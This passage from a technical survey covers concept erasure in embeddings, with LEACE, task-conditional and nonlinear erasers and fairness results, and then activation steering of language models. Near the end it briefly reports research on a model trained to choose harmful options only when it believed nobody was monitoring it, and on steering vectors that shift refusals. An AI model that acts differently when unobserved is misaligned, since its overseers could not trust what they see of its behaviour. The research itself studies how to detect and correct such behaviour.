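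In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the rounds with a single formula that removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values. They also proved exactly what a linear eraser has to achieve.

Belrose and colleagues aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts the unwanted attribute with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The definition covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. They proved that embeddings are linearly guarded if and only if every group defined by the attribute has the same average embedding.

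If all groups have the same average embedding, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing every embedding with its group's average can't raise the probe's average loss, and the replacement makes all the embeddings identical, so the probe can only make a constant guess. If the averages differ, a probe that starts from the best constant guess can always lower its cross-entropy loss by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

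### LEACE step by step

Suppose each post's embedding has two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. The overall average is (3, 1). Posts in dialect A average (4, 1.5), posts in dialect B average (2, 0.5), and the two dialects are equally common. LEACE treats a post at (7, 1) as follows:

1. Center: subtract the overall average, which gives (4, 0).
2. Whiten: rescale so that the data vary equally in every direction. Here that means dividing the first number by 2, which gives (2, 0).
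3. Project: find the part of the result that lies along the line between the two dialects' averages. After whitening, that line is the diagonal, and the part along it is (1, 1).
4. Unwhiten: reverse the rescaling, which gives (2, 1), and subtract this from the original embedding. The post ends up at (5, 0).

The same steps move both dialects' averages to (3, 1). In one line,

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

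where μ is the overall average, W whitens, P projects and W⁺ unwhitens. The forum needs dialect labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new posts.

Deleting the line between the averages without whitening would also make them equal, but it would change the embeddings more, with an average squared change of 3.4 instead of 2.5 in this example. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other guarding formula that multiplies an embedding by a matrix and adds a constant makes a smaller average squared change than the one with whitening.

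### What equal averages leave behind

A simple example shows the limit of the guarantee. Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the posts in dialect A are at −1 and half are at +1, while every post in dialect B is at 0. Both dialects average 0, so the embeddings are already linearly guarded and LEACE removes nothing. But squaring the number gives 1 for every post in dialect A and 0 for every post in dialect B, and a head with one hidden layer can easily learn an equivalent rule.

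A linear head can also treat the dialects differently once the forum adds a threshold. If the forum holds back every post that scores above 0.5, it holds back half of the posts in dialect A and none in dialect B. Linear guardedness equalizes the groups' average scores, but the share of each group that crosses a threshold can still differ.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) measured how much information real embeddings keep after LEACE. The study used 161,840 photos of celebrity faces from CelebA and four frozen image encoders. It formed 85 pairs of yes-or-no attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. In one pair, the task was to recognize a smile and the hidden attribute was high cheekbones. The attackers were classifiers trained to predict the hidden attribute from the erased embeddings of some people and tested on those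 of others.

On the photos used to fit LEACE, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case, as the theorem requires. On photos of unseen people, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. When attackers were also given the answer to the task, they kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that they had on the original embeddings.

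The linear attackers did slightly better than chance because LEACE has to estimate the group averages from a sample. He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the AUROC this error allows:

Φ( √[ (d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)) ] )

Here d is the length of the embedding, n is the number of labeled examples, p is the share of examples with the attribute, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. For embeddings of 768 numbers and two equally common dialects, the estimate is 0.81 with 2,000 labeled posts and 0.61 with 20,000. Real attackers would do worse because they have to estimate the leftover direction. Even so, 2,000 labels may be too few to erase dialect well, even if they are enough to train the forum's head on respect.

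### Hiding a treatment in chest X-rays

The most realistic test by He and colleagues uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares embeddings so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs, which appear in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

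Applying LEACE to embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, reduced a linear head's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. So LEACE left most of the diagnostic information in the embeddings, but a linear head could no longer use much of it.

The erased embeddings still passed two common audits. In the first, a linear probe for the tube scored 0.5 on the fitting data. LEACE guarantees that score on the fitting data, so it is not evidence about new patients. The second audit compares an attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis, because an embedding that is useful for a task must reveal whatever the task's answer reveals (Stadler et al., 2024). Here the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The attacker reached only 0.804, so an auditor might conclude that the embeddings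 disclosed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

When He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Knowing the diagnosis doesn't help with that comparison, so the information must come from the embeddings. A linear attacker reached only 0.606, so most of the information was nonlinear.

Post-hoc orthogonalization, an apparently obvious alternative, did worse. It subtracts from each embedding the part that the protected attribute predicts. On the RAD-DINO embeddings, this made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. Subtracting a constant from the embedding of every image with a tube also shifts those embeddings relative to others with the same diagnosis, and an attacker can learn to recognize the shift.

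### Why the two goals conflict

He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this problem entirely. Global guardedness means patients with and without a tube have the same average embedding. Within-task guardedness means those averages are equal among patients with the same diagnosis. If the task (diagnosis) and the attribute (the tube) are associated, embeddings that satisfy both conditions give a linear head no average difference between the diagnoses.

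The argument takes a few lines. Suppose a linear score reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Its average then depends only on the diagnosis: call it g₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the others. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the same share among patients without a tube. The average score is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for patients with a tube and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for patients without one. The difference is

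(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Global guardedness requires this to be zero, so either the tube and the diagnosis are unrelated (π₁ = π₀), or the score has the same average for both diagnoses and is useless as a linear signal.

The X-ray figures make the cost visible. Consider an ideal score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Patients with a tube average 0.88 and patients without one average 0.11. One way to make the averages equal is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77:

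| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |

A collapsed lung with a tube now scores only slightly above a healthy lung without one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score now also differs between those with and without a tube, which it did not before.

LEACE had much the same effect on the real embeddings. Before erasure, the linear head distinguished images of collapsed lungs with a tube from images showing neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUROC of about 0.95. After erasure, the AUROC fell to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell much less, from 0.886 to 0.808.

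A hospital can estimate this loss in AUROC before erasing anything. Suppose the head separates the diagnoses with an AUROC of Φ(t) both among patients with a tube and among those without, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. After global erasure, the AUROC for comparing a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a tube with a patient who has neither is Φ((1 − β)t), where β = π₁ − π₀. If the original AUROC is 0.90 and β is 0.77, the new one is 0.62. Across the CelebA pairs, predictions made this way from the original embeddings differed from the actual loss by about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, the predicted loss from comparisons between patients with and without a tube was 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

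The conflict remains even with stronger erasure. He and colleagues prove a second version of the result for embeddings that are completely independent of the attribute, so that not even a neural network can predict the attribute from the embeddings alone. If such embeddings keep any information about an associated yes-or-no task, they must still reveal something about the attribute to someone who knows the task's answer.

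### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues therefore propose an eraser called task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It applies the LEACE formula to two directions instead of one: the difference between patients with and without a tube among those with a collapsed lung, and the same difference among everyone else. The direction that separates the diagnoses can stay, even though it helps predict the tube. Fitting the formula requires task and attribute labels, but applying it to a new embedding doesn't.

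The table gives AUROCs for the RAD-DINO embeddings. For the last three rows, lower is better if the aim is to hide the tube.

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
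| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for linear heads, and attackers learned about as much within each diagnosis as they did with LEACE. TC-LEACE would appear to leak more than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804) if all patients were audited together, because the score would also include what the diagnosis reveals.

The linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE, but only among patients without a collapsed lung. Very few of these patients had a tube, so the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 examples. A forum would have the same difficulty if it had labeled very few disrespectful posts in one of its dialects.

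The researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical criteria before the main experiment. All the hypotheses they tested on the X-rays passed, though they had already explored that data. On CelebA, where they had sealed off the test data, one important hypothesis failed. They had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the loss from comparisons between people with and without the hidden attribute. It did so on average for every encoder, but after correction for testing 12 hypotheses at once, the p-values ranged from 0.056 to 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold.

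This is likely because most CelebA pairs are only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes mainly from strongly associated pairs and a single medical example.

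Choosing between the two erasers also involves a value judgment. Suppose the moderators hold back 30% of posts in one dialect and 10% in another. Neither formula distinguishes a real difference in mockery from prejudice among the moderators. TC-LEACE keeps the difference while removing other linear signs of dialect. Because it uses the moderators' verdicts as the true labels, it also preserves any prejudice in them. LEACE would give both dialects the same average score, even if the difference in mockery is real.

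### Keeping more of the task

Holstege and colleagues tried a different way to limit the damage. Their eraser, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version of the paper), makes the groups' averages equal but leaves the covariance between the embeddings and the task label unchanged. It deletes the same direction as LEACE but rearranges the rest differently.

For many outside parties, the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two erasers delete the same direction, a linear head retrained without regularization makes identical predictions after either one. A reversible linear formula converts one set of erased embeddings into the other, so the head can compensate by adjusting its weights. He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers on the X-rays differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC between SPLINCE and LEACE. SPLINCE also doesn't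 avoid the conflict within diagnoses, because it keeps the linear task signal by design.

The choice between the erasers LEACE and SPLINCE matters when the outside party regularizes the head, as the forum probably would, or can't retrain it. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on the final layer of Llama language models, using prompts about people's jobs. They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, but keep that of facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a job's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. After either eraser the factor was close to 1, so the stereotype had little effect. The corresponding factor for factual gender was originally 15.71. LEACE lowered it to 12.14, while SPLINCE raised it to 24.27. SPLINCE protected the factual signal better, but an outside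 party might not want that signal strengthened.

### Nonlinear erasers

Other researchers have tried to prevent neural networks, as well as linear probes, from recovering unwanted information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks to transform the embeddings. Training reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that can detect nonlinear relationships. With a suitable measure of similarity between data points, HSIC is zero only if two quantities are independent.

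After Obliviator erased an attribute, the best of several nonlinear probes predicted it with accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common class. Even the best of the earlier erasers left probes 8 to 14 percentage points above that level. Some of those erasers were meant to stop nonlinear probes, so here too a failed probe doesn't prove that an attribute is gone.

Completely erasing an attribute from embeddings can also remove information needed for other tasks. One common test uses short biographies, where the aim is to hide the person's gender while still predicting which of 28 professions they have. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared erasure methods on frozen BERT embeddings once probes could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance. A classifier trained on the output of one method, Obliviator,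 identified the profession 56% of the time, or 61% if Obliviator had used profession labels during erasure. With their own method, which didn't use those labels, accuracy was 74%.

One method trains a network to compress each embedding x into a new vector z, and a second network to rebuild x from z and the person's recorded gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes statistical dependence between z and gender, measured by HSIC. z still has to keep the other information in x for the reconstruction to be accurate.

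Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the representation z is exactly independent of gender, then z contains no information about gender and keeps as much other information as possible. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute being removed, which is false when some professions employ mostly women. In simulations, small departures from this assumption caused small losses. On Llama embeddings, they reported 81% accuracy in predicting profession, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy, so erasure was less complete there.

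The loss of accuracy from erasure also depends on the encoder and the sample. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender reduced accuracy less on embeddings from Llama and DeepSeek than on those from the older BERT. DeepSeek embeddings lost only a little accuracy when profession labels were available during erasure. Erasure reduced accuracy more when the sample was deliberately skewed so that most happy tweets were in African-American English and most sad ones were not. Similarly skewed labels on a forum should also increase the loss.

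Both groups tested removing race on that tweet data, but its race labels are guesses based on dialect. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

### Fairer decisions without full erasure

An outside party that mainly wants fair decisions may not need to remove all information about a sensitive attribute. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on top of a frozen encoder and splits the network's output into two parts. It pushes information about the sensitive attribute into one part and trains the classifier on the other, called the Fair Space.

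They tested this with three frozen image encoders, using CelebA photos with gender as the sensitive attribute. The network learned its Fair Space while predicting high cheekbones. The researchers then froze it and trained a new linear head to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels. They measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the head classified as young:

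| Frozen encoder | Gap with ordinary training | Gap with FairSplit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 points | 9.1 points |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 points | 12.2 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 points | 9.1 points |

The heads kept at least 95% of their original average precision, a measure of how well they ranked young people first. Fairness learned on one task therefore carried over to a related one, which helps organizations that plan to train more heads.

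The Fair Space still contained information about gender. In tests on four tasks with frozen CLIP, neural networks identified gender with 89% to 97% accuracy, while linear probes reached 50% to 64%, where 50% is guessing. The linear heads made fairer decisions because they couldn't easily use that information.

Shkabrii and colleagues also varied how much the true answer differed between women and men. As the difference grew from 5 to 45 percentage points, FairSplit's loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points. This resembles the conflict He and colleagues describe, in which giving two groups similar predictions reduces accuracy more when the correct answers differ between them.

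FairSplit depends on accurate labels for the sensitive attribute. In a test where the researchers also trained the encoder, the method reduced the gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. The gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, but the method gave no benefit when 30% were wrong. The forum would therefore do better to leave a member's dialect blank than to guess it.

### How attributes are stored, and when erasure is enough

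These results suggest that an encoder doesn't keep an attribute in one removable place. On CelebA, deleting one direction left linear attackers only slightly better than chance, while neural networks still recovered most of the hidden attributes. LEACE deletes the direction of the difference between the groups' averages, but the groups can also differ in how widely their embeddings spread, or in combinations of embedding values that a weighted sum misses. The better results with newer language models suggest that how tightly an attribute is mixed with useful information depends on the encoder, and an outside party can't change that.

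Linear erasure can still be enough for an outside party that controls every later head. The forum could fit LEACE or TC-LEACE on a large labeled sample, apply it to all its stored vectors, and allow only linear heads to use them. Nonlinear information about dialect would remain, but it does little harm because the forum's logistic head isn't trained to detect dialect. The forum should still compare how often the filter holds back posts in each dialect, using new posts and the threshold it actually applies. It should also compare these rates separately for posts that moderators consider respectful and disrespectful.

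The protection weakens if the forum later adds a head with hidden layers or boosted decision trees, or if a linear head receives other inputs that reveal dialect, such as the name of a regional discussion thread. A language model that reviews uncertain cases reads the original post, so erasing dialect from the embedding has no effect on that step.

If the forum gives the embeddings to anyone else, it no longer controls which heads people train on them. In that case, He and colleagues recommend testing whether neural networks can recover the unwanted information among cases with the same task label. If they can, the forum's remaining options are to use a nonlinear eraser designed for the task, or to restrict who may receive the embeddings and how they may use them.

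## Steering vectors in models with open weights

Erasing dialect from stored embeddings changes what the forum's own heads can use, but it does not change how any model writes. With an open-weight chatbot, the forum can also change the activations while the model is writing, for example to steer its draft replies toward the moderators' standard of respect. The usual method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023.

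### How contrastive activation addition works

CAA needs pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the desired behavior and one that doesn't. The forum's 2,000 labeled posts don't come in pairs, so the moderators would have to write or collect a respectful and a mocking reply to each of a few hundred posts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the usual procedure:

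1. Turn each pair into a multiple-choice question with options A and B. Randomize which letter goes with the desired answer, so that the vector doesn't simply encode a preference for A.
2. Append the letter of the desired answer, run the model, and copy the activation at that letter in one chosen layer. Repeat with the other letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average these differences over all the pairs.
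4. When the model answers a new prompt, add the average to its activation at the same layer, multiplied by a strength λ.

In symbols, with a(x, y) for the activation after question x and answer y,

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)], and then a → a + λv

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the forum has two pairs of replies. In the first pair, the respectful reply gives (3, 1) and the mocking one gives (1, 0), a difference of (2, 1). In the second, they give (2, 4) and (0, 5), a difference of (2, −1). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (2, 0). Subtraction removes what the two replies to a post share, and averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from pair to pair. With λ = 1.5, steering changes a new activation from (1, 2) to (4, 2).

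Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a validation set and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that increasing the number of pairs from 150 to 500 changed the vector's direction little for most behaviors, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the two vectors.

### When two values overlap

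A push toward one value usually moves others as well. Let u be a direction of length 1 for respect, and let d be one for deference, meaning reluctance to tell people that they are wrong. Suppose their cosine is 0.4. Adding 5u to an activation raises the readout for respect by 5. It also raises the readout for deference by

d · 5u = 5 × 0.4 = 2

This happens whatever the activation was before. If the cosine were −0.4, the readout for deference would fall by 2.

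The forum can correct for this by subtracting the overlap, using u′ = u − 0.4d instead of u. Because u′ is at right angles to d, adding it doesn't change the deference readout. But each unit of u′ raises the respect readout by only 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so the forum needs 5.95 units to get the same increase of 5. The change to the activation then has a length of about 5.5 instead of 5.

Protecting one value this way requires only a small sacrifice, but the forum would have to find a direction for every other value it wanted to protect, and it can only do so for the ones it thinks of. The correction also applies only to a readout at one layer, so later layers may still turn the change into more deferential replies. The forum would discover this only by reading the replies.

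### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how unevenly steering works. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's persona and opinions, on the two chat models named above. They subtracted the other answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, from the desired answer's logit. They then fitted a line to this difference for λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and called the slope steerability. If the line rises from −1 to 2 over that range, steerability is 1.

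The slopes varied widely from one question to the next, even within one set. On several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, meaning steering made the desired answer less likely. Earlier papers reported averages, which hid this variation.

Some of the variation had nothing to do with the behavior. The models were easier to steer when the desired answer was, say, B instead of A, or "Yes" instead of "No", although the training data contained equal numbers of each. The easier letter differed between sets, so balancing the data doesn't remove this effect.

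Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors under an ordinary prompt and then used them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well under the first prompt mostly worked well under the others, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but some failed. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This tendency was weak, but it is a drawback for outside parties, who mostly want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

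### Predicting which behaviors will steer

Braun's thesis investigates why steering works much better for some behaviors than for others. It tests Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 question sets of the same kind. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work on a set.

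One is directional agreement, which is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the earlier example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) each have a cosine of 0.89 with their average. If they had been (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0) and the cosines would be only 0.32, so the steering vector would describe neither pair well. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences are all about equally long, those ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

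The other predictor is how well the desired and undesired activations separate along the steering vector. Braun divides the distance between the two groups' averages by their spread. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 4. If the standard deviation is 2, the result is 1 and the groups overlap heavily, so shifting every activation by the same amount moves some too far and others not far enough.

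The forum could compute both numbers from its pairs before generating any replies. They are more useful for comparing behaviors than for comparing ways of collecting data. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions or five worked examples added. The additions raised directional agreement considerably, but no format produced better steering than the others overall. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors, which would explain why better prompts didn't help. All of the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers by one model released in 2023.

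### Twenty values on a circle

Most steering studies check only the behavior they target. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested how steering one value affects related values. It used Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which psychologists have tested across many cultures. The theory arranges values on a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement is next to power, for example, while self-direction conflicts with conformity. With 20 values, neighbors are 18° apart, so the theory implies a cosine similarity of 0.95 (cos 18°) for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

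The researchers built a dataset of 26,428 examples. Each has a question, an answer that expresses one of the 20 values, and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that people had already labeled by value, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89% were valid. The main experiments used 200 examples per value, with a tenth of them held back for testing.

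The study compared two families of steering methods. One family, the distribution-driven methods, derives a direction from where the activations for contrasting answers lie. CAA is the simplest of these. SAS first converts activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and then derives a direction in a similar way. SphericalSteer rotates the activation toward the target direction without changing its length, and ODESteer moves it in many small steps.

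Behavior-centric methods instead adjust a vector until the model's answers change. OPT searches for a vector that makes the desired answer more likely and the undesired answer less likely. BiPO trains a vector on preference data so that adding and subtracting it have opposite effects. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of ordinary training on the examples would shift the activations.

For each method, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 value vectors from each vector, computed the cosine for all 190 pairs, and correlated the results with the theory. The table gives these rank correlations for two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. It also shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the pretrained models chose the answer expressing the target value.

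| Method | Correlation, pretrained Qwen | Correlation, instruction-tuned Qwen | Gain on target, Qwen | Gain on target, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

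The first four methods are distribution-driven. On Qwen, OPT raised the target value about as much as SAS did, but its vectors had almost none of the expected structure. The researchers attribute this to OPT accepting any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. On Llama, the two families also differed in structure, but three of the distribution-driven methods steered the target much better as well, so the claim of equal success holds only for Qwen.

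A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, and the model's unsteered activations already reach 0.22. The reported p-value for SAS, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it is calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. The repeat tests are more persuasive. The gap between the families reappeared with fresh examples, with paraphrased ones, and in a coarser test based on Moral Foundations Theory.

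Larger models generally had more of this structure. CAA's correlation rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, weakened the structure for every distribution-driven method. This is a disadvantage for outside parties, who would normally want to steer the assistant version.

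### What steering one value does to the others

Abootorabi and colleagues then steered toward each value and tested the model on the other 19. Under the theory, the effect should decline steadily with distance around the circle from the target. They scored how closely the results followed this order, with 1 for a perfect decline and 0 for no pattern. On Qwen, distribution-driven methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and behavior-centric ones 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, distribution-driven methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and behavior-centric ones scored below zero. Two vectors that look equally good on the target value can therefore affect the model's other values quite differently.

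These scores are relative, because the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect and each tested value's average change. If steering toward achievement made the model choose every other value's answer 8 points more often, the adjusted effects could all be zero. An opposing value that seems to fall may only have risen less than average. Each value also had only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by about 5 points, and the pattern across all 380 combinations is more trustworthy than any single result.

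A vector that follows the human pattern can still have many side effects. A school might want a tutoring chatbot that values achievement but not power over other people. Achievement and power are neighbors on the circle, so a vector that fits the theory should raise both. The school can at least anticipate this and subtract the overlap, which is harder when a vector's side effects follow no known pattern.

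All of these results measure which of two prewritten answers the model picks. They don't show whether a steered model would express the value in its own words, or whether its text would still be fluent. The alternative answer was neutral about the value rather than opposed to it, which makes the test fairly easy.

### Vectors against prompts

An outside party can also steer a model by prompting it, which has been hard to outperform. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, then all the methods that edit activations. Sparse autoencoders did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding on sparse autoencoders, reporting that they can outperform simple baselines.

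A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), also favors prompting. It tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts and 72 pairs of answers per concept. A language model scored each free-text reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The researchers also measured side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. In their main prompting method, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept.

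Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt also caused more side effects. On the larger model, for example, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect as the researchers increased the steering strength. When they tested the vectors in other languages, replies usually still expressed the concept but became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

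Vectors do have the advantage of adjustable strength, and at high settings some made the model express the concept more than the prompt did. Training the vector also tended to strike a better balance than only averaging activations. In the results on values, however, the trained vectors had the less predictable side effects. The two studies measured different side effects, so both findings may be right, and an outside party would need to check both general abilities and neighboring values.

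Yang and colleagues took their concepts from a list of features found inside Gemma 2, some of them about code or mathematics. The best evidence on values specifically comes from Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), who tried in *ValueFlow* to make ten models express 32 values at chosen strengths. Their most successful method was a prompt telling the model, for instance, that it was a person who strongly values or slightly rejects something. They had a language model rank the free-text replies against reference texts because direct ratings were too unstable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about the sign for 48% of them, and ranking reduced this to 29%.

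Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, especially when told to reject a value. In one prompt, the models had to play a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and choose between giving savings to charity and buying a luxury. Gemini chose not to donate, and Claude declined to play the role. Qwen3-32B chose to donate, on the strained reasoning that this would act against the interests of people it was supposed to care about.

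Kim and colleagues also tried two alternatives to prompting on Qwen3-32B. One added persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, and the other trained a small network to inject a value embedding into the model. Both gave only limited control, although prompting had worked moderately well on the same model.

Like activation steering, prompting handles competing values poorly and can have side effects on other values. Asking for two similar values produced roughly the sum of their separate effects, but when the values were opposed, one tended to dominate. When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the most strongly requested one dominated. Asking for some conformity alongside strong universalism could even leave conformity lower than before.

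A prompt's influence can also fade. When Kim and colleagues set a value only in the first turn of a 100-turn conversation, the replies gradually drifted back toward neutral. A steering vector acts every time the model computes a reply, so its effect might last longer, but they didn't compare the two. The forum could also repeat its prompt each turn.

A prompt is the sensible starting point for the forum, and it also works with closed models. Fine-tuning is the next option if the forum has an open model and enough examples. A vector makes more sense when the forum wants to adjust the strength of the steering for each reply, or when the model doesn't follow the prompt.

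### Favorable results

Some methods steer a wider range of concepts than CAA does. Beaglehole and colleagues steer with the same heads they use to detect concepts. They add the direction that most affects each head's prediction, at every layer and token instead of at one chosen place. Their method needs labeled prompts but not matched pairs, so it would suit a forum that already has labels.

The method steered models toward particular human and programming languages, Shakespearean English and different science subjects, including some targets on which earlier contrastive methods failed. Concepts could also be combined by adding their vectors. Most of these targets concern style or subject matter, where success is easy to recognize. The demonstrations don't settle the harder question of whether the method can separate courteous mockery from courteous disagreement.

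Dunefsky and Cohan used the method listed as OPT in the table above to show that a single example can be enough to train a steering vector. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about their paper, describes a test on a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Given two options, the model chose the harmful one only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on one scenario in which the model behaved well.

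Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of its harmful choices to harmless ones. The model's original developers had tried CAA with only examples of good behavior, and their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. Picking the best of several vectors makes the method look better than it is, though the median vector among the stronger ones also did well. In a second test, on requests that models normally refuse, success varied greatly with the training example. Trying a vector on a few validation cases first seemed to help.

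The post accepts that prompting takes little effort and usually works. It mentions a Google DeepMind report in which optimized vectors no longer beat prompting at making Gemini 1.5 more truthful. It argues for steering because models may be deceptive, and telling a deceptive model to be honest might have no effect. A forum that wants politer drafts doesn't face that problem, and it should also consider that OPT's vectors showed almost none of the expected relations between values.

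### Why a readable value can be hard to change

In *AxBench*, directions computed from differences between average activations were among the best at detecting a concept, but no activation method steered the model as well as a prompt. A direction can therefore be good for detecting a concept without being equally good for steering.

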